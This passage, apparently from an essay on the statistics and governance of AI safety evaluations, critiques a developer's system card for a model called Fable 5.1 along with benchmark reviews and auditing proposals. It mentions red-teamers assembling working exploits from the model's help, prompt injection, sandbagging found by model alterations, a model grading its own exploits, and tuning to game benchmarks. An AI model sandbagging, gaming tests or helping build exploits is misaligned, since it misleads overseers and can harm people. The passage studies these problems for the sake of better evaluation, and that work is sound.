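| Upper limit on the failure rate | About 0.55% on claude.ai, if the published margin is a 95% one | Cannot be calculated | 3.1% |

For the direct requests, Anthropic states that it tested the final version of the model without the extra filters that protect it in production. It reports results with and without the instructions that the model receives on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. It also says where the model did worse than its predecessor, mostly on illegal drugs, and describes its grading as deliberately conservative. With the claude.ai instructions, the model refused only 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, so it did not pass by refusing everything. Without them it refused 0%, but Anthropic gives no margin of error or number of prompts for this figure, so a reader cannot apply the rule of three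 to it.

The number of prompts is hard to infer. Without the system prompt, the harmless response rate was 94.67%, plus or minus 0.73 points. That margin would fit about 950 independent trials if it is one standard error, or about 3,600 if it is a 95% interval. The margin on claude.ai would fit about 7,300 or 28,000 trials, respectively. Anthropic may have run the prompts more often on claude.ai, or calculated the margins in a way that accounts for related prompts, but the reader can't tell.

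An overall rate can also hide a bad result in one area. If the 16 areas had equal numbers of prompts, an overall failure rate of 0.47% could mean that the model failed on 7.5% of the prompts in one area and none in the other 15. The overall rate therefore cannot support a claim about any particular harm, such as help with weapons.

Related trials are a bigger problem in the longer conversations. To test whether the model would help with covert influence campaigns, Anthropic used 16 scenarios and generated ten conversations from each. Suppose a model behaved well in all 160. The upper limit on its failure rate would be 1.9% if the conversations were independent, but 17% if the scenario alone determined the outcome. The description of the test doesn't include how correlated the results within a scenario were, so readers can't tell which limit is closer.

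Whether Trajectory Labs' result is a pass depends on the wording of the claim. The testers reported 11 possible breaks, and Anthropic decided after reading the transcripts that Fable 5.1 had given only help that its policy allows. But in four of the sessions, the testers got a working exploit by combining Fable 5.1's work with that of a less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have done about as well unaided. The same testers could check this by attempting the same tasks with the weaker model alone, but the section reports no such comparison. If the weaker model failed without Fable 5.1, the safeguards would have let through help that the exploits depended on.

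The testers adapted as they went along, so the 6,500 requests can't be counted as 6,500 separate trials. The same applies to another company, 10a Labs, which sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. To weigh either result, a reader would need to know how many separate campaigns there were and how often the same testers defeat a safeguard with a known weakness. Shade's successes against Claude Opus 4.5 don't provide that rate for Gray Swan's test, because they involved prompt injection rather than questions in a chat.

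A reader should check whether a developer doubts its reassuring results as readily as its worrying ones. A version of the model without refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people. Those reasons are sensible, but they would apply equally to a reassuring result. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's filters "fully saturate" its test of how many harmful hacking requests they catch.

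### What benchmarks leave out

Many reports rely on public benchmarks and so share their weaknesses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 (81%) cover only predefined, known risks, typically with fixed prompts. Another 33 are designed to find new forms of expected risks, and just two to find entirely unforeseen ones. Only 72 (34%) specify which risks they leave out.

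The review also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of cases that a system passes or fails. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and 14 of those justify the distinctions in a principled way.

Neither habit is wrong in itself. A list of known risks is adequate for a claim about those risks, and Kaur's formulas require every trial to end in a pass or a failure. They become a problem when a developer cites the score as evidence of safety in general, or when a single score covers both insults and bomb-making instructions. Yu and colleagues recommend calling such a score an observed frequency instead of a probability, and combining it with an estimate of how often people make such requests in real use. They calculate that two systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in risk once deployed.

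### Enough evidence for which decision?

Drawing on their experience testing AI products at Microsoft, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Evaluation* that a result can be sufficient for one decision and inadequate for another. One verified case of a model giving usable help with a chemical weapon is enough to justify fixing the model or restricting access to it, even if nobody knows how common such cases are. Choosing between two versions requires testing both under matched conditions. Deciding to release a product may require testing its real consequences, along with access controls, monitoring and the capacity to respond when something goes wrong.

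Anthropic's card gives a good example of evidence for the second kind of decision. The company ran the same automated attacker against Fable 5.1 and three earlier models, with a limit of 400 calls to the model under attack and eight runs per model. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. This result helps to decide whether the new safeguards can replace the old ones, but it doesn't show that either set would stop a skilled person, just as two drugs doing equally well in a trial doesn't show that either works.

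A product can also be more or less safe than the model inside it. A customer service agent may say it has issued a refund when it hasn't, or issue one to someone who doesn't own the account. An evaluator who grades only the conversation will miss both, so Palia and colleagues want the evaluator to check the account records. But a product's access controls may make some of the model's failures harmless. When the product differs materially from the tested system, Palia and colleagues want the developer to explain why the result should still apply, test the changed parts again, or limit the claim to the original system.

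Palia and colleagues propose a written record for each claim. It would end with a short statement of what the evidence supports and under which conditions, what it does not establish, and what the developer should do as a result. The record would name the person who accepted the remaining uncertainty and would allow "insufficient evidence" as an outcome. The proposal is based on professional experience and 12 hypothetical products, not on a trial of the record, and the team concedes that it could turn into a paperwork exercise. Still, a developer who has to write down what a pass doesn't establish will find it harder to let readers assume otherwise.

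### Who should set the difficulty

All of this assumes that someone chose a suitable test. Developers are well placed to choose one because they know how they trained the model, where earlier versions failed and which filters they use with it, but they also benefit from a pass. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 itself, and in one test of hacking ability, the model being tested also judged whether its own exploits counted.

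Outside testers have no product to release, but they often have less access, and how much they need is debated. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a 2024 paper in which Casper and colleagues argue, in the title, that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. The experiments on unlearning and sandbagging support their view, since tests that altered the models found abilities that prompts had missed.

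Outside testers have interests too. An alarming result brings a research group attention and a testing company new clients. A company that the developer pays, and may hire again, has the opposite incentive. Readers often can't judge how much any of this matters, because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports, system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail of their methods. (Anthropic's card does better than that. It names the testers and describes what they found.)

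One partial remedy is to keep the test items private. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has a hidden set of prompts and a practice set. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's rules. Developers must not use techniques that raise the score without making the system correspondingly safer, such as training it to refuse the benchmark's topics selectively. If a developer advertises a system with its result, that system must have the same weights, instructions and safety features as the one tested. If a developer breaks the rules, even by accident, MLCommons can publicly correct the record, restrict the use of its trademarks or permanently ban a system.

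Hidden prompts prevent a developer from training on the exact questions, but not from training on similar ones. The rule against tuning is meant to prevent that too, but it is hard to enforce, and MLCommons relies on technical measures and periodic declarations from developers. Comparing a system's scores on the practice and hidden prompts would show if it had memorised the practice set, but not if it had been tuned to the benchmark's topics, because it would then do well on both.

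Private items also have a drawback, because outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Kelly and colleagues had to discard many questions, which suggests how many faults a hidden set might contain if nobody reviewed it independently. Secrecy also doesn't make a test hard enough. To show how difficult their benchmark is, Ghosh and colleagues included OLMo 1.0, an older model with less safety training. If that model does badly, the benchmark can detect weak safeguards, though perhaps not subtler flaws. Ghosh and colleagues had reason to worry about accidental passes, since some open models in a pilot test with images appeared safe only because they had misunderstood the requests.

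The organisation behind a benchmark may also depend on the companies it grades. Companies that sponsored AILuminate could choose to have their systems included in the first results, and several of the benchmark's authors work for AI developers. These ties are a reason to have someone independent examine the design, though they don't show that anyone made the test easier.

Kaur wants independent evaluators to judge whether a test has enough trials, covers the right cases and would generalise, instead of only running more tests. This is the most important of the three remedies, because private items and rules against tuning protect a good test but can't fix one that was too easy from the start. The reviewer needs to know what the developer knows about the system, and should approve the stress level, the harm rates and the pass mark before anyone sees a result.

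Blind controls can counteract a tester's incentives to report too few flaws or too many. A tester who goes easy on the developer will tend to miss a planted flaw, and one who wants a headline will tend to report a flaw in a clean system.
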